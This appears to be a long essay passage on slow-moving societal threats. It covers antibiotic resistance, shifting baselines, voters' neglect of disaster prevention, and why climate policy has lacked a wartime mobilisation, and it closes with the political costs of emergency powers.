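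Antibiotic resistance develops through natural selection. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, while those with a resistance mutation, or a resistance gene acquired from other bacteria, survive and multiply. Every course of treatment, in hospitals or on farms, adds a little to this selection, and resistant strains travel with people, animals and food, so no single place or decision is responsible.

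There were many early warnings about antibiotic resistance. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about it in his Nobel lecture in 1945. By 1948, more than half of the staphylococci tested at one London hospital were resistant to penicillin. Methicillin, developed to overcome this resistance, reached patients in 1959, and researchers found bacteria resistant to it within about two years. New drugs kept arriving for decades, so each alarm passed. Boin and colleagues describe a more general pattern in which successfully treating a symptom can make people lose interest in the underlying threat, which then keeps growing.

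In 2024, researchers on the Global Burden of Disease project published in *The Lancet* estimates of the death toll from drug-resistant infections. They made two comparisons, because a patient with a resistant infection might have died even if the drugs had worked.

| Deaths that would not have occurred if | 2021 | Forecast for 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| the bacteria had been susceptible to the drugs | 1.14 million | 1.91 million |
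| the patient had not had the infection at all | 4.71 million | 8.22 million |

The estimates rely heavily on models because many poorer countries test few samples. Families also rarely learn of the connection, because a death certificate is likely to list pneumonia or the illness that brought the patient to hospital.

By the narrower measure, the toll was already about 1.06 million in 1990. Deaths among young children have since fallen by more than half, largely because they catch fewer serious infections, while deaths among people over 70 have risen by more than 80 per cent. The total has stayed stable despite these changes, so a minister has little reason to treat this year as more urgent than the last.

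Governments have responded only in part. In 2024 they agreed at the United Nations to reduce deaths, by the broader measure, by 10 per cent by 2030. But new antibiotics are a poor investment because doctors rightly keep them in reserve, so few are sold. The American firm Achaogen won approval for one in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. England's health service now pays an annual fee for some antibiotics regardless of how much it uses. Like the wartime promise to buy unsold machine tools, this gives firms a reason to invest before they have customers.

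Boin and colleagues argue that a society may recognise a creeping crisis and still choose to live with it because people value the things that cause it, such as cheap antibiotics. A doctor who withholds an antibiotic takes a risk with her own patient, while the benefit is spread across the world and depends on what other doctors do. Health ministries have known about antibiotic resistance for decades, so the main missing condition is the expectation that others will show the same restraint.

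### How quickly people get used to change

People may also fail to notice a slow change because their idea of normal moves with it. In 1995, the biologist Daniel Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural level, and so underestimated how much earlier fishing had removed.

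*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how fast people's baseline for normal temperatures can move. The researchers used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the local average for that week in 1981 to 1990. They also accounted for the county's temperatures over the previous fifteen years.

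People posted more about the weather when a cold week was unusually cold for the place and season, or when a hot, humid week was unusually hot. But after about five straight years of similar cold, they no longer posted more about it. The extra posts about unusual heat faded even faster, though that result is less precise. People seemed to judge the weather mainly against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

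People might have stopped commenting on unusual temperatures because they had adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years, so the weather was still making people less happy.

A moving baseline can hide a very large change. If temperatures rise steadily by 0.05 degrees a year and people always compare today with conditions four years earlier, they notice a difference of 0.2 degrees. After fifty years they still notice only 0.2 degrees, although the temperature has risen by 2.5. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 high-emissions simulations of the twenty-first century. Even in these simulations, an average of 26 per cent of years were cooler than people would have expected.

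These results are good evidence of what people find worth mentioning, but weaker evidence of what they believe or want their governments to do, since someone can worry about climate change without posting about a warm day. Moore and colleagues say the connection needs more research, and they expect people to find storms, floods and wildfires harder to get used to.

If gradual change is hard to see, presenting it differently might help. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They told 799 Americans about a fictional town with a lake where people skated in winter. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs so the trend was equally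 strong in both.

On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the temperature graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average, and people who saw the lake graph rated it at 7.5. The standardised difference was 0.40. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would have given a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61 per cent of the time. The result also held for five real lakes, with averages of 6.7 and 7.8.

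A second experiment suggests why. Liu and colleagues asked 398 people whether they saw a point where the pattern in a graph changed markedly. Among those shown a lake graph, 73 per cent said yes, compared with 56 per cent of those shown a temperature graph. Neither graph had such a point, because the researchers had generated the data with a steady trend. People who thought they saw one also rated the effect of climate change as greater. A statistical model built to detect sudden changes was also more prone to find a false one in the lake data, because a gradual change is harder to explain as ordinary variation when each data point is a simple yes or no than when it is a temperature.

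The experiments took about two minutes and measured impressions, so they can't show that anyone would pay more tax or vote differently. People who live beside a lake also see one winter at a time, not eighty at once. Part of the effect comes from seeing a sudden change that never happened, so it raises awareness but makes people's impressions somewhat less accurate. In the threshold games, players cooperated well when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute. Residents who see that their lake no longer freezes learn that something has changed, but not how much they must do about it.

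### Why politicians gain more from relief

Preparing for a disaster also makes it less visible. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect.

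An average dollar spent on preparedness prevented an estimated $7 or more of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. But from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average for past projects, and the next project might prevent less damage, but preparedness would still pay for itself if the return fell by nine-tenths.

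Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons for the difference. Relief often arrives as a payment to a particular household soon after the storm, whereas a levee protects everyone at once. When the levee holds, residents can't see the flood it prevented, and the president who paid for the levee may have left office. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2023) found a similar pattern in France, where voters did not reward mayors for prevention plans, although the plans reduced the harm disasters did to municipal budgets.

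Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the view that voters don't want prevention. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that in their survey of Americans, 69 per cent preferred prevention and 20 per cent preferred relief. Most wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes. Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as others.

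Both findings can be right, because they measure different things. Voters may want prevention but not know which politicians have funded it, whereas they hear about relief because it follows a disaster already in the news. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. People in the climate survey similarly underestimated one another's willingness to pay. Politicians who expect no support for prevention have little reason to propose it, so voters get no chance to show that they would support it.

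### Slow problems that people acted on

People often explain inaction on slow dangers with the story of the "boiling frog", which jumps out of hot water but stays in water that warms gradually until it dies. Moore and colleagues use the phrase for their own results but call the story apocryphal. In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz reported that a frog in slowly warming water tried to escape, unless he had removed its brain.

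The concept of a creeping crisis can encourage the same assumption. Under the definition of Boin and colleagues, a threat qualifies only if the authorities have done too little about it, which excludes slow dangers that governments handled well. The definition also covers COVID-19, which went from a few cases to full hospitals within weeks. It is a useful description of a kind of failure, but it cannot show that slowness causes the failure. To find out whether it does, we need to look at slow dangers that people did act on.

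Leaded petrol is one danger that never triggered mobilization. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel, mainly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce smog. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to make the agency limit lead for health reasons too. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level in Americans' blood fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre as refiners used less lead. The agency used that evidence to order a further cut of about 90 per cent in the mid-1980s. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

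Smoking declined without a comparable technical change. In 1950 British and American researchers published strong evidence that it caused lung cancer. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report made the danger common knowledge, and governments followed with warnings, advertising bans and taxes. Evidence in the 1980s that smoke harmed bystanders gave non-smokers their own reason to demand restrictions. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with about 12 per cent in 2022. Tobacco still kills more than seven million people a year worldwide.

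Antibiotic resistance is harder to deal with on most of the five conditions.

| | Leaded petrol | Smoking | Antibiotic resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger | Blood tests found lead in nearly everyone | Studies compared smokers with non-smokers | Few families learn that resistance contributed to a death |
| Expecting others to act | A country's children benefited from its own ban | People who quit benefit whatever others do | Restraint in one country loses value if others overuse the drugs |
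| A way to decide | National regulators could control a few refiners | National governments could tax and restrict sales | Millions of doctors, patients and farmers decide, under many governments |
| Resources and cooperation | Refiners could make unleaded petrol at modest extra cost | Quitting saves money, but nicotine is addictive | New drugs are expensive to develop and earn little |
| Enough time | Blood levels fell within a few years | Risks fall after people quit | Resistance may persist after doctors use a drug less |

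The second row is probably the most important. A government could protect its own citizens from lead or tobacco without waiting for a treaty, and other governments could then copy what worked. The campaigns against both also had organisations that kept pressing for action between elections, and measurements that showed whether a policy was working.

Lead and tobacco show that people sometimes respond to gradual dangers, but two successes can't show how often such responses work, and these two are well known partly because they succeeded. Neither was a mobilization. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, more than seventy years after the refinery deaths, and smoking killed millions of people while governments debated what to do. Slow regulation could still work because ending the exposure helped the people who came later. Regulation that slow would come too late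 for a danger that becomes irreversible after thirty years.

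## Why has climate change not been met with a wartime effort?

Climate change is the hardest case for the view that societies act once the stakes are clear. Governments have understood the danger for more than thirty years, they have the money to act, and much of the technology is commercially available. Yet no country has reorganised its economy to stop the warming, as many did to fight the Second World War.

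### What governments knew and what they did

In 1965 scientists advising President Lyndon Johnson warned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could noticeably change the climate by 2000. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments, reported that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall immediately by more than 60 per cent just to stop the gas accumulating. The best date for official understanding is 1992, when more than 150 governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, whose stated aim was to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. Under the convention, richer countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

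According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that. At those rates, annual emissions reached about 1.6 times their 1990 level by 2025, when they were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. More than half of all the carbon dioxide that people have ever released from fossil fuels was released since 1990.

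In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares their pledges with these goals every year. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a reprint of UNEP's latest summary, gives these cuts from the 2025 level:

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |
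| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Expected if governments keep their new pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |

In 2035 emissions would still be 16 billion tonnes above UNEP's 1.5°C path and 6 billion above its 2°C path. The 1.5°C path is a new one that lets warming peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then brings it down. Measured against the old 1.5°C path, which is now out of reach, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. *UNEP says emissions must nearly halve by 2035 to limit global warming* (2026) quotes Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, as saying "We procrastinated".

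The world has warmed by about 1.4°C. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that current policies would bring warming to 2.8°C by 2100, and current pledges would bring it to 2.6°C. If governments also kept their net-zero promises, warming would be about 2.1°C.

The 1.5°C path requires emissions to fall by an average of 5.7 per cent a year for ten years. Fossil fuel emissions fell by about 5 per cent in 2020, when governments closed much of their economies, and rebounded the next year.

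### The talks in Antalya

In November 2026 governments met in Antalya, Turkey, for COP31, the annual conference under the 1992 convention. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels in the closing agreement, and more than 130 parties refused to adopt a text without one. The talks ended two days late and, for the first time since 2009, without an overall agreement.

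Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for the pact's collapse. They say the EU threatened to walk out even though many developing countries would have accepted the text. They were writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries.

On either account, a minority could stop everyone else. Governments have never agreed on voting rules for the convention, so they decide by consensus. The 130 parties were about two-thirds of the membership, roughly the majority needed to tighten the limits in the ozone treaty. Voting alone would not have cut emissions, because the closing text set no binding limits. Governments did settle 36 other items, according to the Turkish presidency's count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Around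 80 countries signed a separate pledge to get 35 per cent of the energy they use from electricity by 2035, Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports.

### Free riding among states

Economists usually explain the failure as Olson's free-rider problem, with countries in place of individuals. Scott Barrett showed in 1994 how little a voluntary treaty may achieve in these conditions. A simple version of his model has ten identical countries. Each tonne cut is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* tonnes costs a country *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts one tonne, because any further cut would cost it more than it would gain. Treaty members also count one another's benefits, so each member of a treaty with *k* members cuts *k* tonnes.

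| Treaty members | Total cut | Each member's net gain | Gain to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| None | 10 | 9.5 for every country | – |

All ten countries would do far better by cooperating than by acting alone, but any one of them would do better still by leaving the treaty while the others stayed. Only a treaty with three or fewer members is stable.

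William Nordhaus proposed a remedy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Countries that agreed to a minimum carbon price would put a tariff on all imports from countries that did not. In the example, a penalty above 31.5 would keep all ten countries in. In Nordhaus's model of the world economy, small tariffs held together a large club that made deep cuts, while clubs without tariffs achieved almost nothing. The European Union now has a milder version, a charge for the carbon in imported steel, cement and a few other goods, which developing countries complained about at Antalya.

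### Conflict over assets

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that the main struggle takes place inside countries, between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose. In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021), Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale distinguish the two sides by what they own. Some depend on assets that warm the climate, such as oil fields and coal-fired power stations, and others on assets that warming will damage, such as coastal homes and fisheries. Strong climate policy could ruin oil field owners and weak policy could ruin coastal homeowners, so both may be fighting for their livelihoods.

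The fight over climate policy has so far favored those who stand to lose from it. A coal company can calculate what a carbon tax would cost it next year, but a family living by the sea can't tell how much a particular law would protect its house. Makers of solar panels and electric cars also gain from climate policy, but they were few and small when the fight began.

### Harm to people who have no say

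In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner puts more weight on who suffers. He argues that people alive now benefit from cheap energy and leave much of the harm to later generations, who cannot bargain with them or punish them. Each new generation is then tempted to do the same, and the problem gets worse. Poorer countries are in a similar position because they have emitted little, suffer early and have few ways to pressure richer ones. Gardiner also warns that comfortable people tend to accept arguments and treaties that let them feel they are acting.

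If he is right, solving the free-rider problem would not be enough, because today's governments could cooperate perfectly and still leave too much warming to future generations.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations.

| | Free riding | Conflict over assets | Harm to people without a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who resists cuts | Any government that would pay for them | Owners of fossil fuel assets, and states that live on the income | Most people who are comfortable now |
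| When policy changes | When staying out becomes costly | When one side gains power | When the harm reaches voters themselves |

The dispute at Antalya is hard to explain as free riding. A free rider wants other countries to cut emissions as much as possible, because it shares the benefit. But Saudi Arabia and its allies opposed a text that encouraged other countries to use less oil. An exporter loses income when its customers use less oil, so this was a conflict over assets, though between states rather than within them.

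Reversals of national policy support the same conclusion. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, after a change of government. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026, reversing course each time the White House changed parties. These reversals came after different groups gained influence over the government, while countries' incentives to free ride had changed little.

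Many countries also do less than their own interests would justify. Ian Parry, Chandara Veung and Dirk Heine estimated in 2014 that the twenty largest emitters would benefit from an average carbon price of about $57 a tonne even if they ignored the climate, mainly because burning less coal would reduce air pollution for their own citizens. A country free riding on others' emissions cuts would still gain from such a price. Few of the twenty charged anything close to it, though filters on chimneys could provide some of the health benefit without cutting carbon.

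Aklin and Mildenberger's main evidence is that governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries were doing. For example, most countries stayed in the Kyoto Protocol after the United States rejected it in 2001. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because free riding does not require governments to react to one another. In Barrett's example, a country outside the treaty cuts one tonne whether the others cut ten or none. Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg made a similar objection in 2023.

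Some governments do react to what other countries do. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones. Senators may also have used foreign free riders as an excuse to protect industries at home, but that excuse could work only if voters cared about fairness between countries. UNEP suspects that American resistance has recently weakened other countries' pledges, although wars and energy prices may have contributed.

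Europe's response to the 2022 gas crisis supports Gardiner's argument. After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut its gas deliveries, the European Union used about 18 per cent less gas from August 2022 to March 2023 than in the same months of recent years. Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied gas about seven months after construction began. High prices and a mild winter helped, but governments that had changed their energy systems slowly for decades acted within months when their own voters faced cold homes. Conflict over assets was also milder than usual, because the main loser was a Russian exporter with no votes in Europe.

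The treatment of poorer countries also fits Gardiner's argument. In 2025 governments promised that by 2035 they would triple the money for helping countries adapt to warming. According to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), they could not agree at Antalya on the starting amount.

Conflict over assets therefore best explains who blocks climate policy and why the policy keeps changing. Gardiner's argument explains why the blockers meet so little resistance, since many of the people with most to lose from climate change are poor, foreign or unborn. Free riding matters most to governments that already want to act, because they fear losing industry to countries that don't.

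The claim that societies mobilize when the stakes are clear holds up better if it is limited to dangers that will soon hurt the people who have the power to decide. Someone could defend the broader claim by arguing that climate change, which has many features of a creeping crisis, has never felt urgent enough. But people can say that after any failure. In 2024 the world had its first calendar year more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and the pledges that followed were too weak.

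### Would a wartime programme work?

In *Is wartime mobilisation a suitable policy model for rapid national climate mitigation?* (2013), Laurence Delina and Mark Diesendorf examined how several countries mobilised for the Second World War. They wanted governments to have a plan ready in case a sudden climate disaster made drastic action politically possible. They concluded that wartime methods of raising money and redirecting labour could be useful, but that the lack of democratic process was a severe limitation.

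Wartime methods of finance carry over well. Like the Defense Plant Corporation, a government can pay for power lines and factories that private firms consider too risky, and promise to buy unsold heat pumps. Governments could also pay to retrain workers and share out scarce equipment, such as the large transformers that new power lines need.

The sums are also much smaller than in wartime. In 2023 the International Energy Agency estimated that reaching net zero by 2050 would require investing about $4.5 trillion a year in clean energy by the early 2030s. That is roughly 4 per cent of world output, whereas the United States spent more than 40 per cent of its national income on the military at the peak of the Second World War. Money is therefore not the main obstacle for the world as a whole, though poor countries pay high interest and would need help.

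The war effort differed from climate policy in other ways too. War orders gave firms new business, and carmakers resumed making cars when peace returned. Climate policy also has to close working coal mines permanently, so the conflict over assets is much harsher. The government bought nearly all the aircraft, whereas hundreds of millions of households choose their own cars and boilers. American rationing ended within about five years, but the energy transition has to last through many elections. Cutting emissions, unlike arming, gives a country no advantage over its rivals.

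Waiting for a climate Pearl Harbor would be a poor strategy in any case. Disasters often lead to spending on relief instead of prevention, and each strikes only some countries. By the time a disaster persuaded everybody, much of the warming would be irreversible for centuries. Delina and Diesendorf are still right to want a plan ready.

### Slow success

Climate policy may be working without a mobilization. In 2013 Delina and Diesendorf thought the world was heading for at least 4°C of warming by 2100. UNEP's recent projections, including those in PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), are lower:

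| UNEP report | Current policies | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The fall in projected warming since 2013 is real progress, but not all of it is due to policy. Some older projections assumed that coal use would keep growing strongly, which may never have been likely. A change of method accounts for 0.1°C of the fall between 2024 and 2025. Projected warming under climate pledges then rose, which NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) attributes to the American withdrawal and to higher estimates of past emissions.

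Solar power is the best evidence of deliberate control. From 2000 Germany guaranteed producers of solar electricity a high price for twenty years, and households paid for it through their bills. The guarantee created a market, Chinese manufacturers expanded to serve it with their own government's support, and prices collapsed. Solar panels have become roughly 20 per cent cheaper each time the total number ever made has doubled, so ten doublings reduce the price to about 11 per cent of where it started. Goksin Kavlak and colleagues (2018) attribute about 60 per cent of the fall in panel prices between 1980 and 2012 to private research, learning and larger factories, all of which a growing market encourages. German households therefore paid for a worldwide benefit, which free-rider theory would not predict. Cheap panels also created firms and workers with a stake in climate policy.

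World solar capacity grew about eightfold between 2015 and 2024, and electric cars went from under 1 per cent of new car sales to more than a fifth. Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) puts climate finance at an average of $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, up 32 per cent from the previous two years and a little under 2 per cent of world output. Three more increases of 32 per cent would bring it to about $4.4 trillion a year in 2029 and 2030, close to the International Energy Agency's figure, although the two measures cover somewhat different spending. The trend may not last, and a global total can hide a lack of investment in poor countries.

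The effect on emissions is visible but too small. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) reports that growth in total carbon dioxide emissions slowed from 1.7 per cent a year in one decade to 0.3 per cent in the next. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. If demand keeps growing at its present rate, their annual expansion would have to be 50 per cent larger to stop emissions rising.

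Researchers expect fossil fuel emissions to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, but Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) links the fall largely to the conflict in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which reduced oil use. Total carbon dioxide emissions will probably still reach a record because of fires and forest loss.

Individual countries have done better. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set legal limits on emissions for successive five-year periods, and the country met the first three. Emissions within its borders are now about half their 1990 level, and it closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Recession and the decline of heavy industry helped, but the government stated its goals beforehand and reached them, so Britain exercised control without anything like a mobilization. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their greenhouse gas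 emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

Governments worldwide have probably influenced future warming, making it less than it would have been, but they have not controlled it in Pettit's sense, because they have not steered it to the goals they set in 1992 or 2015. Slow progress also does more harm with climate change than it did with tobacco, because carbon dioxide accumulates. Every five years of emissions at the present rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

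UNEP's path back to 1.5°C relies on later generations removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2100, an average of more than 4 billion tonnes a year from now on. New forests absorb about 2 billion tonnes a year, but permanent deforestation releases about twice that. Newer methods, such as machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, together remove less in a year than the world emits from fossil fuels in half an hour.

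## What does using emergency powers cost?

Delina and Diesendorf thought wartime methods could speed up climate policy, but they worried about the lack of democratic process in wartime government. Emergency action can do lasting political harm. A government may keep some of the money and authority it took for a crisis, and a leader may turn emergency powers on the people who are supposed to control him.

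### The ratchet effect

The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman argued that in settled times voters have a fairly stable idea of how much tax is tolerable, which limits what governments can spend. In a war, people accept much higher taxes. By the time it ends they are used to them, so the government can keep part of the increase and spend it on things it could not afford before. Wars also make people notice old problems. When British officials evacuated city children to the countryside in 1939, many host families saw for the first time how unhealthy poor children were.

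Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *Government Expenditure by Economic and Functional Categories*, call the resulting steps in British public spending "displacement". Spending was about 12 per cent of national product in 1913, 24 per cent in the late 1920s and 37 per cent in the mid-1950s. The tendency of government powers or spending to fall only part of the way back after an emergency is now called the ratchet effect.

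Robert Higgs, who disputes the usual picture of wartime prosperity, gave a fuller account in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* (1985) and then in his book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). Lanke (2014), a blogger who reviewed the book, quotes its five stages. The numbers here are only an illustration:

1. Precrisis normality: government grows at its usual rate, say 2 per cent a year from a size of 100.
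2. Expansion: it grows rapidly when the crisis begins, say to 300.
3. Maturity: it stays near that size while the crisis lasts.
4. Retrenchment: it shrinks when the crisis ends, say to 140.
5. Postcrisis normality: it grows at the usual rate again, but from a higher level.

If the first four stages took ten years, ordinary growth alone would have brought government to about 122. The ratchet is therefore 18 points, not 40. Measuring a real ratchet requires estimating how government would have grown without the crisis.

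Higgs thinks retrenchment is incomplete partly because officials and firms that gained from the new programmes defend them, and court rulings that upheld emergency measures remain as precedents. But he thinks the main reason is that people who have lived under a new power come to regard it as normal. People in the Twitter study got used to unusual weather in a similar way.

### How well does the ratchet fit the record?

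Official American figures for the Second World War give two different answers:

| | 1940 | 1944 | 1948 | 1953 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal spending, % of GDP | 10 | 43 | 11 | 20 |
| Income tax returns, millions | 15 | 47 | 52 | 58 |

Spending fell almost to its prewar level within three years of the war, then rose again for new reasons, the Korean War and the Cold War. Income tax coverage never fell back. By 1948 most people who filed a return owed tax, and employers kept deducting it from wages, as they had since 1943.

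The First World War had a clearer lasting effect on spending. The federal government spent $0.7 billion in 1916, $18.5 billion in 1919 and $2.9 billion in 1927. Adjusted for inflation, spending in 1927 was about two and a half times what it was in 1916. But more than a quarter of the 1927 spending was interest on debt, nearly all from the war, so part of this ratchet came from paying for the war rather than from a new role for government.

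Statistical tests also give mixed results. The relation between British public spending and GDP has changed abruptly four times since 1836, and only two of those changes coincided with major upheavals. Governments can also grow without crises. The Independent Institute, which publishes Higgs's book, estimates that by the 1980s the American government was three to six times its 1900 size on conventional measures. Sweden fought in neither world war, yet its public spending rose from about 10 per cent of national income in 1913 to about 60 per cent in 1980. Voting rights, ageing populations and rising incomes probably explain much of the growth in both countries.

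Higgs has replied to economists that spending is the wrong thing to watch. He says that government's scope and power matter at least as much but can't be tracked in a tidy series of numbers, in a passage reproduced by the blog Liberty and Responsibility (2013). The history of one American law supports him, because none of it would show up in a graph of federal spending. Congress passed the law in 1917 to let the president control dealings with the enemy. President Roosevelt used it in March 1933 to close every bank in the country, and Congress amended it within days to cover peacetime emergencies. President Nixon's lawyers later relied on it to defend the 10 per cent import surcharge he imposed in 1971. In 1977 Congress moved the peacetime powers into a narrower law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but kept the wording about regulating imports. President Trump used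 that wording in 2025 to put tariffs on most of the world.

Emergency powers that outlast a crisis can also be useful. A government that can already deduct tax from wages can pay for the next mobilization more easily, so its latent control has grown. The public's latent control has grown too, but only if people can still control the government.

### Do emergencies weaken democracy?

A state of emergency is a formal declaration that gives a government powers it normally lacks, such as ruling by decree or banning meetings. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version of the study gave 59 per cent. Lührmann and Rooney explain how they calculated that earlier figure in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency.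 That can erode democracy* (2019). They matched records of declared emergencies with the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) ratings of democracy, which are made by more than 3,000 experts. The ratings included 54 cases of substantial erosion or collapse. They adjusted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

"75 per cent more likely" is a relative figure. If 4 in 100 democracies began to erode in a year without an emergency, 7 in 100 would begin to erode in a year with one, so most emergencies would still do no lasting damage of this kind.

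It is harder to tell whether declaring an emergency causes democratic decline. A leader who already wants to escape democratic limits has a reason to declare an emergency, and a coup attempt or an insurgency may damage democracy whether or not anyone declares one. These causes are difficult to separate in Turkey. After the failed coup of July 2016, President Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that greatly strengthened the presidency. But Turkish democracy had been weakening for years before the coup attempt, and any government would have had reason to make arrests after it.

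In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz finds that democratic decline is linked to emergencies declared for domestic crises that people caused, but not to those declared for natural disasters. If the powers were harmful by themselves, disaster emergencies should have had some effect too. Disaster emergencies may simply be shorter and narrower, but the result fits the view that the harm depends largely on the leader's motives and on whether there are opponents to use the powers against. Peltz also finds less abuse where courts and opposition parties can oversee the government.

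*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy less through emergency powers than through the growth of security agencies and a populist style of politics. Leaders can also use emergency powers without formally declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a stream of presidential orders in India as undeclared rule by decree, which a data set of emergency declarations would not include.

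The association is therefore real, but the 75 per cent figure probably overstates how much harm emergencies cause by themselves. Emergencies are most dangerous under leaders who were already trying to weaken the opposition, and those leaders are also more likely to declare them.

### Constitutions and the pandemic

About 90 per cent of constitutions contain rules for emergencies, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of a 2024 book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. The rules specify who can declare an emergency, when, and what powers follow. *Terrorism and emergency constitutions in the Muslim world* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) cites earlier research that found such rules effectively constrained democratic governments after terrorist attacks.

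But giving leaders more power does not clearly save lives. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that natural disasters of a given severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. They suspect that some governments use disasters as a pretext. Countries that expect terrible disasters might also write stronger powers into their constitutions, so the correlation doesn't prove that these powers cause more deaths, but it still counts against the assumption that more powerful leaders make people safer.

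The pandemic tested these rules almost everywhere at once. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* warned early on that 48 countries were at high risk of democratic decline. Its main example was Hungary, where parliament passed a law on 30 March 2020 that let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely and made some reporting on the pandemic punishable by up to five years in prison.

A year later, V-Dem's annual report gave a more reassuring picture of democracies, most of which had acted responsibly, though 9 had committed major violations of international standards and 23 moderate ones. Closing schools or banning large gatherings did not count as a violation if the measure was proportionate, temporary and applied to everyone equally. About two-thirds of all countries had restricted the media, and about a third had used emergency measures without a time limit. Governments that violated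 the standards did not record noticeably fewer deaths, although governments that censor the press may also hide deaths.

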